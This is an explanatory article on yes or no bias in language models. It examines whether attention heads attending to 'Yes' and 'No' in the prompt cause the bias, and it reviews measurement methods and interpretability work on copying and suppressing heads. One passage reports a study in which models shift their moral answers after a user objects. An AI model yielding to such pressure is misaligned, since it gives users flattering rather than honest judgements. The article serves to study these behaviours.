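# Attention to "Yes" and "No" in the prompt as an explanation of yes or no bias in language models

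## What is yes or no bias, and what does it mean to attend to an answer word?

A prompt that asks a language model for a yes or no answer usually names both words. A simple example reads:

> You are given a question and you MUST answer Yes or No. Question: What is 1+1? Is the answer 2? Answer:

The answer candidates are the two words the prompt permits, "Yes" and "No". Yes or no bias is a model's tendency to give one of them more often than the questions warrant. This bias matters when people rely on a model for a verdict without an explanation, such as when they ask it to confirm their own answer or to mark another model's work as pass or fail.

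Detecting a yes or no bias takes many questions with known answers. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, produced such questions by adding "Is the answer ...?" to the end of ordinary test items with short answers. The right response was "Yes" when they filled in the correct answer and "No" when they filled in a wrong one generated by GPT-4.

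Suppose that two models each face 1,000 questions of this sort, half of them with the correct answer filled in, and that both get 800 right. One model makes 100 mistakes in each half, so it answers "No" 500 times. The other rejects 180 correct answers but accepts only 20 wrong ones, so it answers "No" 660 times. The two are equally accurate, but the second leans heavily towards "No", which is called negative bias. Yu and colleagues detect this bias by comparing precision (the share of "Yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true "Yes" cases that the model answers with "Yes"). In the example above, the balanced model scores 80% on both, while the leaning model has a precision of 94% and a recall of only 64%. Some models lean strongly towards "Yes" instead, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026).

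"Bias" is ambiguous here. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates three things that a single yes or no answer combines: the verdict on the proposition, the word that expresses it, and that word's position in the prompt. In the example above, a surplus of "No" could come from a readiness to reject whatever the question proposes, a preference for the word "No", or a preference for the option printed second. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) make a similar point with the same sum in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. A model that denies that 1+1 equals 2 may have the arithmetic wrong, or it may favour the word. An explanation based on the words in the instruction fits a preference for a word or its position more naturally than a general readiness to reject.

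### From the prompt to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream.

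Every layer has a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time, and an attention part, which carries information from one position to another. The attention part consists of attention heads working in parallel. There are a great many of them: Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all, by the count that Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) give in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

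At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together yield a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the two vectors. The score is high when query and key point in similar directions. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

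Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights that a head gives out from one position sum to 1. The condition $m \le i$ is the causal mask, which restricts each position to itself and the positions before it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out what the head then does, which in slightly simplified notation is

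$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\, W_O$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$, and $W_O$ is a table of learned numbers that converts the blend of value vectors into a vector the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$. A head that gives "No" a weight of 0.3 therefore adds 0.3 times the converted value vector from "No", plus the converted vectors from the other tokens, each multiplied by its own weight.

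After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the next token is either the most probable one or drawn at random according to those probabilities. For the example prompt, the gap between the logits of "Yes" and "No" matters most. If the logit of "No" is higher by one, "No" is about 2.7 times as probable as "Yes".

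Saying that a head attends to a word therefore means that one of these weights is large, not that the head notices or understands the word. A large weight also doesn't determine what the head does with the word. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head draws on is separable from what it reads from them and what it writes. A head could give most of its weight to "No" and raise the logit of "No", lower it, or affect something else.

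Much of the weight often goes to an attention sink, a token that receives a very large share of attention although it carries little information (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Attention Sink in Transformers*). The sink is frequently the first token. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of all attention went to the first token. A common explanation is that the weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and putting the surplus on a token with a small value vector changes the output least.

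### Where "Yes" and "No" stand in the example

The example prompt has 28 tokens if each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one, though tokenizers differ in detail. A marker for the start of the text usually comes before them.

| Position | Text |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | You are given a question and you MUST answer |
| 10 | Yes |
| 11 | or |
| 12 | No |
| 13 | . |
| 14–26 | Question: What is 1+1? Is the answer 2? |
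| 27–28 | Answer: |

The model produces its answer from position 28, the final colon. A head at that position can spread its weight over the start marker and all 28 tokens, including "Yes" 18 places back and "No" 16 places back. An even spread would give each position about 3.4%. If the start marker receives 80%, the remaining tokens average 0.7%. "Yes" and "No" may therefore both receive very little weight, so any comparison between them has to use small numbers.

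The ratio between the two weights is easier to handle than the weights themselves. In the softmax formula both have the same denominator, which cancels:

$$\frac{a_{28,12}}{a_{28,10}} = e^{\,s_{28,12} - s_{28,10}}$$

If the attention score for "No" is one point higher than the score for "Yes", "No" gets 2.7 times the weight of "Yes". If it is two points higher, "No" gets 7.4 times the weight. An attention sink can shrink both weights without changing their ratio.

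Because of the causal mask, positions 10 and 12 cannot receive any information from the question, which comes after them. As long as the instruction stays the same, their keys and values are the same for every question. The question can therefore influence the ratio only through the query at the last position. If a head forms much the same query at the end of every prompt of this type, it will favour the same word every time. This is one simple way a lean toward one word could arise regardless of the content of the questions.

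The mask also lets position 12 take in information from "Yes or" but prevents position 10 from taking in information from "No". A difference in attention to the two positions may therefore reflect the order of the words as well as their meaning.

Attention from positions before 28 also matters, because heads at positions 13 to 27 can draw information from "Yes" and "No", and a later layer can carry it to the final position. Yu and colleagues therefore score a head by adding up its attention over all positions after the instruction. In *Attention Speaks Volumes*, a study of social stereotypes, Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2024) measured attention from the last token alone. They put a grandson and a grandfather into a short scene, asked which of them was not comfortable using the phone, and measured the attention each received. When a tokenizer split a candidate such as "grandfather" into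 several pieces, they counted only the first piece. "Yes" and "No" are seldom split because they are short, common words.

### The hypothesis and its three claims

Yu and colleagues posted their paper in July 2024 and published it in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They start from the general claim that when an instruction offers a transformer two answer candidates, "the candidate with the larger attention weight generally appears in the response". Negative bias can then be seen as coming from greater attention to "No". They offer no experiment or earlier work to support the general claim, but use it as a rationale that they set out to validate with their own measure. This measure, the negative attention score, is how strongly an attention head attends to "No" rather than "Yes" in the instruction.

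This reasoning contains at least three claims, and the evidence that would support one of them need not support the others.

The weakest claim is that heads attend unequally to the two words. Anyone with access to a model's weights can check this directly, and Yu and colleagues show the attention pattern of one head that favours "No" on three questions from three different test sets. On its own this is not very surprising, because a thousand heads are very unlikely to all be exactly balanced, particularly as the two words stand in different places. It becomes interesting if the same heads favour "No" across very different questions, or if the heads that favour "No" outweigh those that favour "Yes" in the model as a whole.

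A stronger claim is that unequal attention to "Yes" and "No" is correlated with the bias. A correlation between attention to "No" and the answer "No" is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because even an unbiased model could show a strong one. A model that makes no mistakes answers "No" whenever "No" is correct, and if some of its attention heads copy the word from the instruction when it does, attention to "No" will rise and fall with the answer "No". Better evidence would be a correlation between attention to "No" and wrong "No" answers, on questions where "Yes" is correct, or a comparison showing that models with a stronger bias also have more unequal attention.

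The most important claim for an explanation is that the inequality causes the bias. If it does, moving weight from "No" to "Yes" in the relevant heads, while changing nothing else, would reduce the surplus of "No" answers. Yu and colleagues' phrase "originating from" implies something like this, although their limitations section leaves the causes and mechanisms of negative bias to further research. In the follow-up paper, Song and colleagues more cautiously describe the bias as closely related to attention.

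Attention could accompany the bias without causing it, because a head's attention weights result from earlier computation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) shows how this can happen when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question. The prompt asked when the Second World War ended and listed three years, with 1945 as option B. The researchers could trace the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt, but they did not find this a helpful explanation, because it left open why the heads attended to B rather than to A or C. They found that the heads responded to a signal, already computed by other parts of the model, that marked an option as correct.

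Something similar may happen in yes or no questions. If earlier layers have already produced a signal for "this is wrong" at position 28, that signal can enter the queries of later heads and direct them to "No". Their attention to "No" would then correlate with the answer, but the bias would have started in the earlier layers. The later heads might still strengthen the bias, which would make them part of the cause, or they might only duplicate information already in the residual stream.

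Attention can also help determine a yes or no answer without falling on either answer word. Kamath and colleagues gave the same model the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and found heads that compare the stated colour with the banana. When they weakened the signal for yellow and added one for red, the attention of these heads shifted and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". This is good evidence that attention helps determine such answers, but it doesn't support Yu and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about attention to the words "Yes" and "No" in the instruction.

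The causal claim is also a matter of degree. In the invented example, the leaning model gave 160 more "No" answers than the balanced one. Unequal attention to the answer words might account for 150 of those extra answers or for only five, and in either case attention would cause some of the bias.

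## Which way do models lean, and what exactly do they lean towards?

### Telling bias from error

A model that is bad at arithmetic gives wrong answers of both kinds, so bias shows in the balance between them. The leaning model in the invented example has these counts:

| | Answers "Yes" | Answers "No" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is right | 320 | 180 | 500 |
| "No" is right | 20 | 480 | 500 |
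| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The model's precision of 94% is 320 out of 340 in the first column, and its recall of 64% is 320 out of 500 in the first row. Its yes-rate, the share of all questions that it answers with "Yes", is 34%, although "Yes" is right half the time. Recall divided by precision always equals the number of "Yes" answers divided by the number of questions where "Yes" is right, here 340/500 or 0.68. Recall is therefore below precision exactly when the model answers "Yes" less often than "Yes" is right.

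The gap between precision and recall doesn't show how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes or no judgements, separates this ability from the lean. In the theory, each question supplies some amount of evidence for "Yes". The amount is higher on average when "Yes" is right, but it varies at random around that average. The response criterion is the amount of evidence needed for a "Yes". Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. If $H$ is the share of true "Yes" cases that get a "Yes" (the same as recall) and $F$ is the share of true "No" cases that get one, then

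$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, $d'$ is sensitivity and $c$ is the criterion. A criterion of zero means no lean, and a positive one means a lean towards "No".

The balanced model in the example has $H = 0.80$ and $F = 0.20$, which gives a sensitivity of 1.7 and a criterion of 0. The leaning model has $H = 0.64$ and $F = 0.04$, which gives a sensitivity of 2.1 and a criterion of 0.7. Both models get 80% of the questions right, but the leaning model is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a neutral criterion, it would get about 85% right.

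A simpler measure of the lean is $H + F - 1$, which ranges from −1 for a model that always answers "No" to +1 for one that always answers "Yes". The leaning model scores −0.32. We can't tell from these numbers what causes a lean. Attention to "No" in the instruction could shift the criterion, but so could a general preference for the word "No", which calibrating the outputs would remove.

### The direction on questions with known answers

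Yu and colleagues tested four small open models on yes or no versions of five test sets. StrategyQA and MuSiQue require combining several facts, GSM8K and MATH contain math problems, and AR-LSAT contains logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. Recall was below precision in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test set. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many "Yes" answers a model gave for every 100 questions where "Yes" was right.

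| Model and test set | Precision | Recall | "Yes" answers per 100 true "Yes" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, StrategyQA | 0.919 | 0.795 | 87 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.587 | 0.336 | 57 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 0.527 | 0.136 | 26 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, GSM8K | 0.546 | 0.837 | 153 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, MATH | 0.556 | 0.810 | 146 |

Yu and colleagues describe the pattern as high precision and low recall, and interpret it as excessive caution about "Yes". This description fits StrategyQA and MuSiQue, where precision was between 0.84 and 0.92. On the other three sets it was 0.52 to 0.66, hardly better than guessing when about half the right answers are "Yes". For Llama on GSM8K, the reported figures imply that it answered "Yes" to 34% of the correct solutions and about 25% of the wrong ones, a sensitivity of roughly 0.25. Llama did lean towards "No" there, but "caution" is a poor description because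 it was mostly guessing.

Gemma is an exception, answering "Yes" about one and a half times as often as it should have on both mathematics sets. A model's lean could also change with the prompt. When Yu and colleagues put four worked examples before each GSM8K question, Llama's recall rose to 0.720 and its precision fell to 0.543, so it now leaned towards "Yes". Mistral and Qwen2 7B reversed in the same way.

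A larger comparison, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, shows no common direction among 29 models tested on 14,320 short English prompts. A typical prompt states that someone must be at a party and asks whether it is true that they are probably there. Some inferences are valid and others are not, and the questions come in affirmative and negated forms, so neither answer is always right. The measure of bias is accuracy on the "Yes" items minus accuracy on the "No" items, which equals $H + F - 1$.

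Fifteen models leaned towards "Yes" and fourteen towards "No". The extremes were +0.84 for Qwen 3 0.6B and −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B. Within the Qwen 3 family, the direction alternated with size: the 1.7B model scored +0.53, the 4B model −0.57, the 8B model +0.28 and the 14B model −0.39. Larger models tended to lean less strongly in three of the four families tested, but the lean didn't weaken steadily with size in any of them.

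The wording of the question mattered about as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Yes" to 23.5% of questions that asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 84.5% of those that asked whether it was "not correct" or "not valid", even though the right answers were the same. One possible reason is that people often use "Is it not correct that ...?" to invite agreement, in which case "Yes" means the conclusion is correct.

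### Opposite wordings

Researchers can also measure a lean without knowing the right answers, by asking each question in two opposite forms. If "agree" and "disagree" are true opposites, a consistent model answers "Yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?". Adding the shares of "Yes" answers to the two forms and subtracting 1 gives the lean on the same scale as before.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. He gave five models nine tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt asked, for instance, whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void", and the yes or no version asked "Is this clause valid?". Across 3,394 English items, switching to the yes or no version raised the number of answers equivalent to "Void" in every model. The increase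 ranged from 31% for Llama 3.3 70B (from 1,626 to 2,131) to 203% for Mistral Small 24B (from 690 to 2,088). The German and Polish results showed no consistent direction.

Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "No", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. His evidence that they do so when "No" expresses agreement comes from the "Do you disagree?" prompts, and his counts don't support it well. He compares the number of "No" answers to these prompts with the number of times the model chose the second option, such as "Void", in the neutral version. But "No, I don't disagree that it is valid" corresponds to the first option, "Valid". GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version and answered "No" to the "disagree" prompt only 1,476 times, which is a shortage of "No" answers.

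A consistent model would give 3,394 "Yes" answers across the "agree" and "disagree" prompts combined. GPT-4o gave 3,335, and the other four models gave between 4,076 and 4,414, so by this measure those four leaned towards "Yes". Under both wordings, all five models rejected the proposed classification more often than in the neutral version. That looks more like a readiness to reject than a preference for "No", though the neutral version always listed the options in the same order and may itself have favoured the first one. Some of the additional rejections were also correct. For Mistral, the change to yes or no raised correct rejections by 181% and wrong ones by 49%.

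Newer models lean towards "no" on plain moral questions. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave eight models up to 105 short moral stories in six languages and collected 1.1 million replies. They asked each question in two versions with opposite terms, such as "wrong" and "right", and measured a keying bias, which is half the lean defined above. When the prompt told the model to start with yes or no, this bias favoured "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. It averaged −0.11, so a model whose judgement was evenly divided would answer "yes" to each version about 39% of the time. The average for each model ranged from −0.05 for GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol to −0.19 for Qwen3.8-27B.

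With negative questions, such as "Do you not agree with what he did?", the sign of the bias changed in 19 of the 48 combinations. These changes don't necessarily mean that the preference reversed, because "yes" in reply to such a question can mean "I agree" or "I do not agree", depending on the language and phrasing. A second model judged each reply by its whole sentence, and disagreed with the standard reading of the opening word in 31% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3% for plain ones. The sentences expressed nearly the same judgements as in replies to plain questions, so a shift in the count of "yes" answers to negative questions largely reflects how the models use the word.

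The lean can also change during a conversation. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven closed models answer moral questions twice, with or without an objection from the user in between. Without an objection, the lean was at most 0.066 in either direction. With an objection, it mostly moved towards "no", by up to 0.26 for Sonnet 4.6. The lean without an objection may have been small partly because each model could see its own earlier answer.

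### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

Comparing opposite wordings rules out a simple moral disagreement, but a surplus of "no" answers can still have several sources. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* is the most thorough attempt to separate them. It covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, with 1.35 million trials. The trials use twenty moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and the main analysis includes eighteen of them.

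Models rated how acceptable each course of action was, which gave a measure of their stance that didn't depend on yes or no answers. The rating question had 24 versions, which varied the scale, its direction and the wording. A model's stance is the average rating of one course minus that of its alternative. On a scale from −1 to +1, logically equivalent versions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, whereas the lean in yes or no answers reached 0.9.

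The yes or no questions then independently varied the verb ("approve" or "oppose") and the order of the answer words. The table shows what three simple models would answer.

| Question and printed order | Disapproves of the action | Always prefers "no" | Always prefers the last option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? yes or no | no | no | no |
| Do you approve? no or yes | no | no | yes |
| Do you oppose? yes or no | yes | no | no |
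| Do you oppose? no or yes | yes | no | yes |

In the first row all three give the same answer, so a prompt of that form alone can't distinguish them. Over the four rows they come apart. Let $d_{\text{yes first}}$ be the lean over the two verbs when "yes" comes first, and $d_{\text{no first}}$ the lean when "no" does. Then

$$\text{word} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}), \qquad \text{position} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}})$$

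A negative word term is a pull towards "no", and a negative position term is a pull towards the last option.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest lean, −0.91 in the usual order, which is close to answering "no" to everything. This was the sum of a word term of −0.70 and a position term of −0.21. When "no" came first, the two terms partly cancelled and the lean shrank to −0.49. Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, with a word term of −0.40 and a position term of −0.33. The exact size of Sonnet's lean is uncertain because many of its replies didn't contain a readable answer, which left fewer than half of the planned sets of matching questions.

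The four prompts can't separate a preference for a word from verdict attachment, the study's term for a preference for affirming (or rejecting) whatever the question proposes, however the model has to express this. A model might have either preference, so the study tested for verdict attachment by having models answer with letters. One prompt assigned A to yes and B to no, and another reversed the assignment. Varying the verb, the assignment and the order gives eight combinations. A model biased towards the letter A chooses it under both assignments, while a model that tends to affirm changes letter when the assignment changes.

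For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, verdict attachment was close to zero. They leaned towards a word and a position in the prompt, not towards rejecting. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning, by contrast, had a verdict attachment of +0.42, a strong preference for affirming that remained when numbers, symbols or foreign words replaced the letters. A test with balanced wordings would have missed this preference, because the model's ordinary lean was only −0.08 and its word term −0.03. Claude Sonnet 5 also favoured affirming, by +0.26 without reasoning and +0.32 at a low reasoning setting.

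Much of the Luna effect may come from the pair "approve" and "oppose", which are not perfect opposites, rather than from affirming in general. The original opposite question was the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "approve". When a follow-up instead completely rewrote the question to propose the alternative action, Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and none of these values was clearly different from zero.

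The models do not divide cleanly into older ones that prefer words and newer ones that prefer verdicts. Claude Opus 5 without reasoning, one of the newer models, had pulls towards a word, a position and a letter at once. Sonnet 5 had the largest pull towards the word "yes", although it leaned towards "no" in every language in Huang and colleagues' plain questions. The two Google models favoured the first option, and every Claude model with a sizeable position term favoured the last, but the direction could change when other labels replaced "yes" and "no".

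Reasoning before the answer reduced the largest leans but did not remove every part of them. Sonnet 4.5's overall lean moved 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position term from −0.13 to −0.02, but the pull towards the word remained.

All these leans appeared mainly on dilemmas where the model's stance was close to neutral, as expected if something adds a constant amount to the logit of one answer. Adding 1 to the logit of "no" reduces the probability of "yes" from 50% to 27% if the model is undecided, but only from 99% to 97% if it is nearly certain. A small measured lean can therefore mean that the model has no preference between the words, or that the questions were easy for it. Attention to "no" in the prompt could add this constant, but so could anything else that favours the word regardless of the question.

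### Which of these leans could attention to the answer words explain?

Yu and colleagues' prompt offers "Yes or No" in that order, so "No" is both the last option and the word that rejects whatever the question proposes. The negative bias they measured could therefore reflect a preference for the word "No", for the last option or for rejecting the proposal. A head's greater attention to "No" has the same three possible explanations.

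If attention heads attend more to "No" because of the word itself, both the extra attention and the surplus of "No" answers should remain when "Yes or No" is changed to "No or Yes" in the prompt. If they attend more to whichever candidate comes last, both should shift to "Yes". In Sonnet 4.5, most of the lean remained after this change, which fits attention to the word better than attention to the position. But other preferences for the word would explain the result equally well, and nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the model's attention weights.

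Verdict attachment is harder to explain this way. The prompts with letters still contain "yes" and "no", as in "A for yes", so attention heads could attend to one of these words. But copying that word to the output would not produce the answer, which is a letter. Some part of the model would have to look up the letter that goes with the word, or settle on affirming before any head attends to the word or the letter. Researchers could examine this directly in open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, for which *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports a verdict attachment of +0.26 with the letters A and B.

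The hypothesis also has to explain why some models lean towards "Yes". Adding four worked examples to the prompt changed Llama 3 8B's lean on GSM8K from "No" to "Yes", although the two answer candidates stayed the same. If attention to those two words causes the bias, the model's attention should also have shifted towards "Yes". If the model still attended more to "No", then other tokens, such as the answers in the examples, or a different mechanism must have caused the change.

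## How can attention to a word in the prompt change the chance that it becomes the answer?

An attention head can make "No" a more likely answer by copying the word from the instruction to the output. In the example prompt, where the model answers from the colon at position 28, the copying takes four steps:

1. The head forms a query from the residual stream at position 28.
2. The query matches the key at position 12 well, so "No" gets a large attention weight.
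3. The head multiplies the value vector at position 12 by that weight and converts it with $W_O$ into a vector, which it adds to the residual stream at position 28.
4. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. If the head's addition points in the direction of the vector for "No", the logit of "No" rises.

The query and key matrices used in steps 1 and 2 form the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices used in step 3 form its OV circuit, which determines what the attended words add to the residual stream. These circuits have separate parameters, so two heads can attend equally to "No" while one raises the chance that the model answers "No" and the other lowers it.

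Let $w_{\text{No}}$ and $w_{\text{Yes}}$ be the stored vectors for the two answers. Leaving aside a final rescaling of the residual stream, the head changes the logit difference (No minus Yes) by

$$\Delta = \sum_j a_j\, p_j, \qquad p_j = (v_j W_O) \cdot (w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Yes}})$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $p_j$ is the push token $j$ would give if it received all of the head's attention.

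### The same attention with different results

Suppose that a head gives 0.3 of its weight to "No" and 0.1 to "Yes", and that the remaining 0.6 goes to tokens that don't affect the difference. Each answer word pushes by 2 towards itself. The net push is then 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. If the model was undecided before, the probability of "No" rises from 0.50 to $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 0.60. Small changes to the example give very different results:

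| Case | Push through "No" | Push through "Yes" | Net push | P(No) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word pushes by 2 towards itself | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 | 0.60 |
| Each word pushes by 2 away from itself | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| "Yes" pushes by 6 towards itself, "No" by 2 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| As in the top row, but with weights of 0.03 and 0.01 | +0.06 | −0.02 | +0.04 | 0.51 |

The attention weights are identical in the top three rows. In the bottom row, "No" still gets three times the weight of "Yes", but most of the remaining weight goes to an attention sink, and the push is a tenth of its former size. The ratio of the weights is therefore a poor guide to their effect on the answer, which is one reason researchers dispute how much attention weights explain.

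A push of 0.4 is modest, but the pushes of different heads add up. Ten heads like the one in the top row would together push by 4, which would raise the probability of "No" from 50% to 98%.

### Heads that copy names and letters

Some heads copy what they attend to. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model preferred the right name, here "Mary", in 99.3% of cases. To find the heads responsible, they used a form of activation patching. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence with different names, and measured how much the gap between the logits of the two original names changed.

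Three heads contributed most to the right answer, and Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. On average, these heads gave the right name an attention weight of 0.59. The researchers then computed the output each head would produce if it attended only to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

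Multiple-choice questions are closer to the yes or no format because the prompt lists the permitted answers. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied these questions in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model with 5,120 attention heads. They measured each component's direct effect on the logit of the correct letter, excluding any influence through later components. They found that 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks supplied 80% of the positive direct effect. Transplanting the activity of these 45 components from a prompt with a different correct answer switched the model to that answer in most cases.

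The heads fell into four groups with blurred boundaries:

| Group | Where attention from the final position goes |
|---|---|
| Correct letter heads | The letter of the right option |
| Single letter heads | Mostly one fixed letter |
| Uniform heads | All four letters about equally |
| Amplification heads | The last few tokens of the prompt |

The single letter heads are the closest match to what Yu and colleagues propose for "No". The attention of these heads didn't seem to depend on which option was correct, so if they copy, they favour the same letter on every question. But Lieberum and colleagues did not test whether these heads made Chinchilla favour some letters, and they chose subjects in which the model did well. Uniform heads could also favour one letter if that letter's value has a stronger effect than the others. In the toy example, a strong "Yes" value similarly cancels the extra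 attention to "No".

Lieberum and colleagues looked most closely at the correct letter heads. They proposed that the keys encode an option's place in the list, the query encodes the place of the right option, and the values encode the letter. Queries and keys reduced to three dimensions worked as well as the full ones on ordinary questions labelled A to D. With random capital letters as labels, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, so the heads also seem to use the identity of the letters.

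With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and the correct letter heads seemed not to contribute. In a less systematic check, the values at the digits looked intact but the heads gave them almost no attention, so the heads may have been able to copy digits but failed to attend to them. A head that carries "No" to the output in one prompt could also do nothing when the prompt offers "False" or "Incorrect" instead.

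### What later work on multiple choice changed

The 2023 study used one type of test on Chinchilla, an old model that DeepMind never released. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) examined three small open models on three sets of questions and again found that a few heads produced the answer letter. In Olmo 7B Instruct, a single head in layer 24 supplied most of the information that determined the letter. Heads in later layers then raised that letter's logit, and some of them favoured particular letters. The feed-forward blocks raised the logits of all four letters about equally, whereas most of the influential ones in Chinchilla had favoured one or two letters. Attention therefore had a larger part in choosing between the candidates than it had in the earlier study.

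The same experiments also showed a preference that copying can't explain. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D in their middle layers and switched to the right labels only in later layers. Training alone can evidently make a model favour a familiar answer symbol in its middle layers, and it might make a model favour "No" in the same way.

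Later research also examined how the heads select which letter to copy. Kamath and colleagues found a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku that marks an option as correct. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this can't be the whole mechanism. If the options come before the question, the causal mask prevents the question from affecting the model's representations of the options, so those representations can't mark which option answers it. Yet some Llama 3 models answered at least 90% of questions correctly in either order, and nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects in both.

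The post acknowledges that the overlap is only suggestive, because the same final heads could respond to different signals from earlier layers. But the argument about the mask applies fully to the example prompt, where only the query can depend on the question.

A model can also select an option before it selects the symbol for that option. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the answer from the internal states of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. Right after the last option, the probes could identify the winning option's position in the list. When the researchers shuffled the letters, the probes could not read the new letter at that point, though they could just before the answer. Transplanting the signal the probes had picked up changed the answer only when it was done at the final token.

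If yes or no questions work in a similar way, the model first computes whether to accept or reject the proposal and then finds the word for that answer. Attention to "No" in the instruction would mostly belong to the second step. Copying the word from the prompt could still bias the answer towards "No", but any preference for rejecting would arise before the copying.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) re-examined a head that selects multiple-choice answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of the passages on which the head was most active contained a multiple-choice question, and it also helped with labelling sentiment and with dialogue. In every example the paper examined, the head's OV circuit copied content from the attended token. The differences between examples were all in the QK circuit, which matched content that the model had marked as relevant. Heads of this type are sometimes called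 select-and-copy heads, and it is reasonable to expect that the more they attend to "No", the more they push the model towards answering "No".

Other studies have found heads that attend to possible answers in different tasks. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads in the middle and late layers that attend back to the words "True" and "False" in logic problems, where these words are truth values rather than options in an instruction. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports small sets of heads, in models from Phi-3 to Llama 3 70B, that attend to the answer in a passage.

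### Heads that lower the word they attend to

GPT-2 small also has heads that match the second row of the toy table. Wang and colleagues found two of them, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, and called them negative name mover heads. They attend to the same names as the name movers but lower those names' logits.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what the layer 10 head does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers called this copy suppression. Judging by the head's weights, for 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 77% of its effect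 on the model's predictions remained.

A suppressing head attends to a word because the model is already likely to answer with it. Its attention to "No" could therefore correlate positively with the answer "No", even though the head makes that answer less likely. Anyone who inferred the head's effect from this correlation would get the direction wrong.

Where a head attends doesn't show whether it promotes or suppresses a word. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examined GPT-2 small on prompts where copying a false statement competes with recalling a fact. All of the heads with large effects attended to the same word. The heads that most strongly promoted copying included the three name movers, and the two that most strongly opposed it were the negative name movers.

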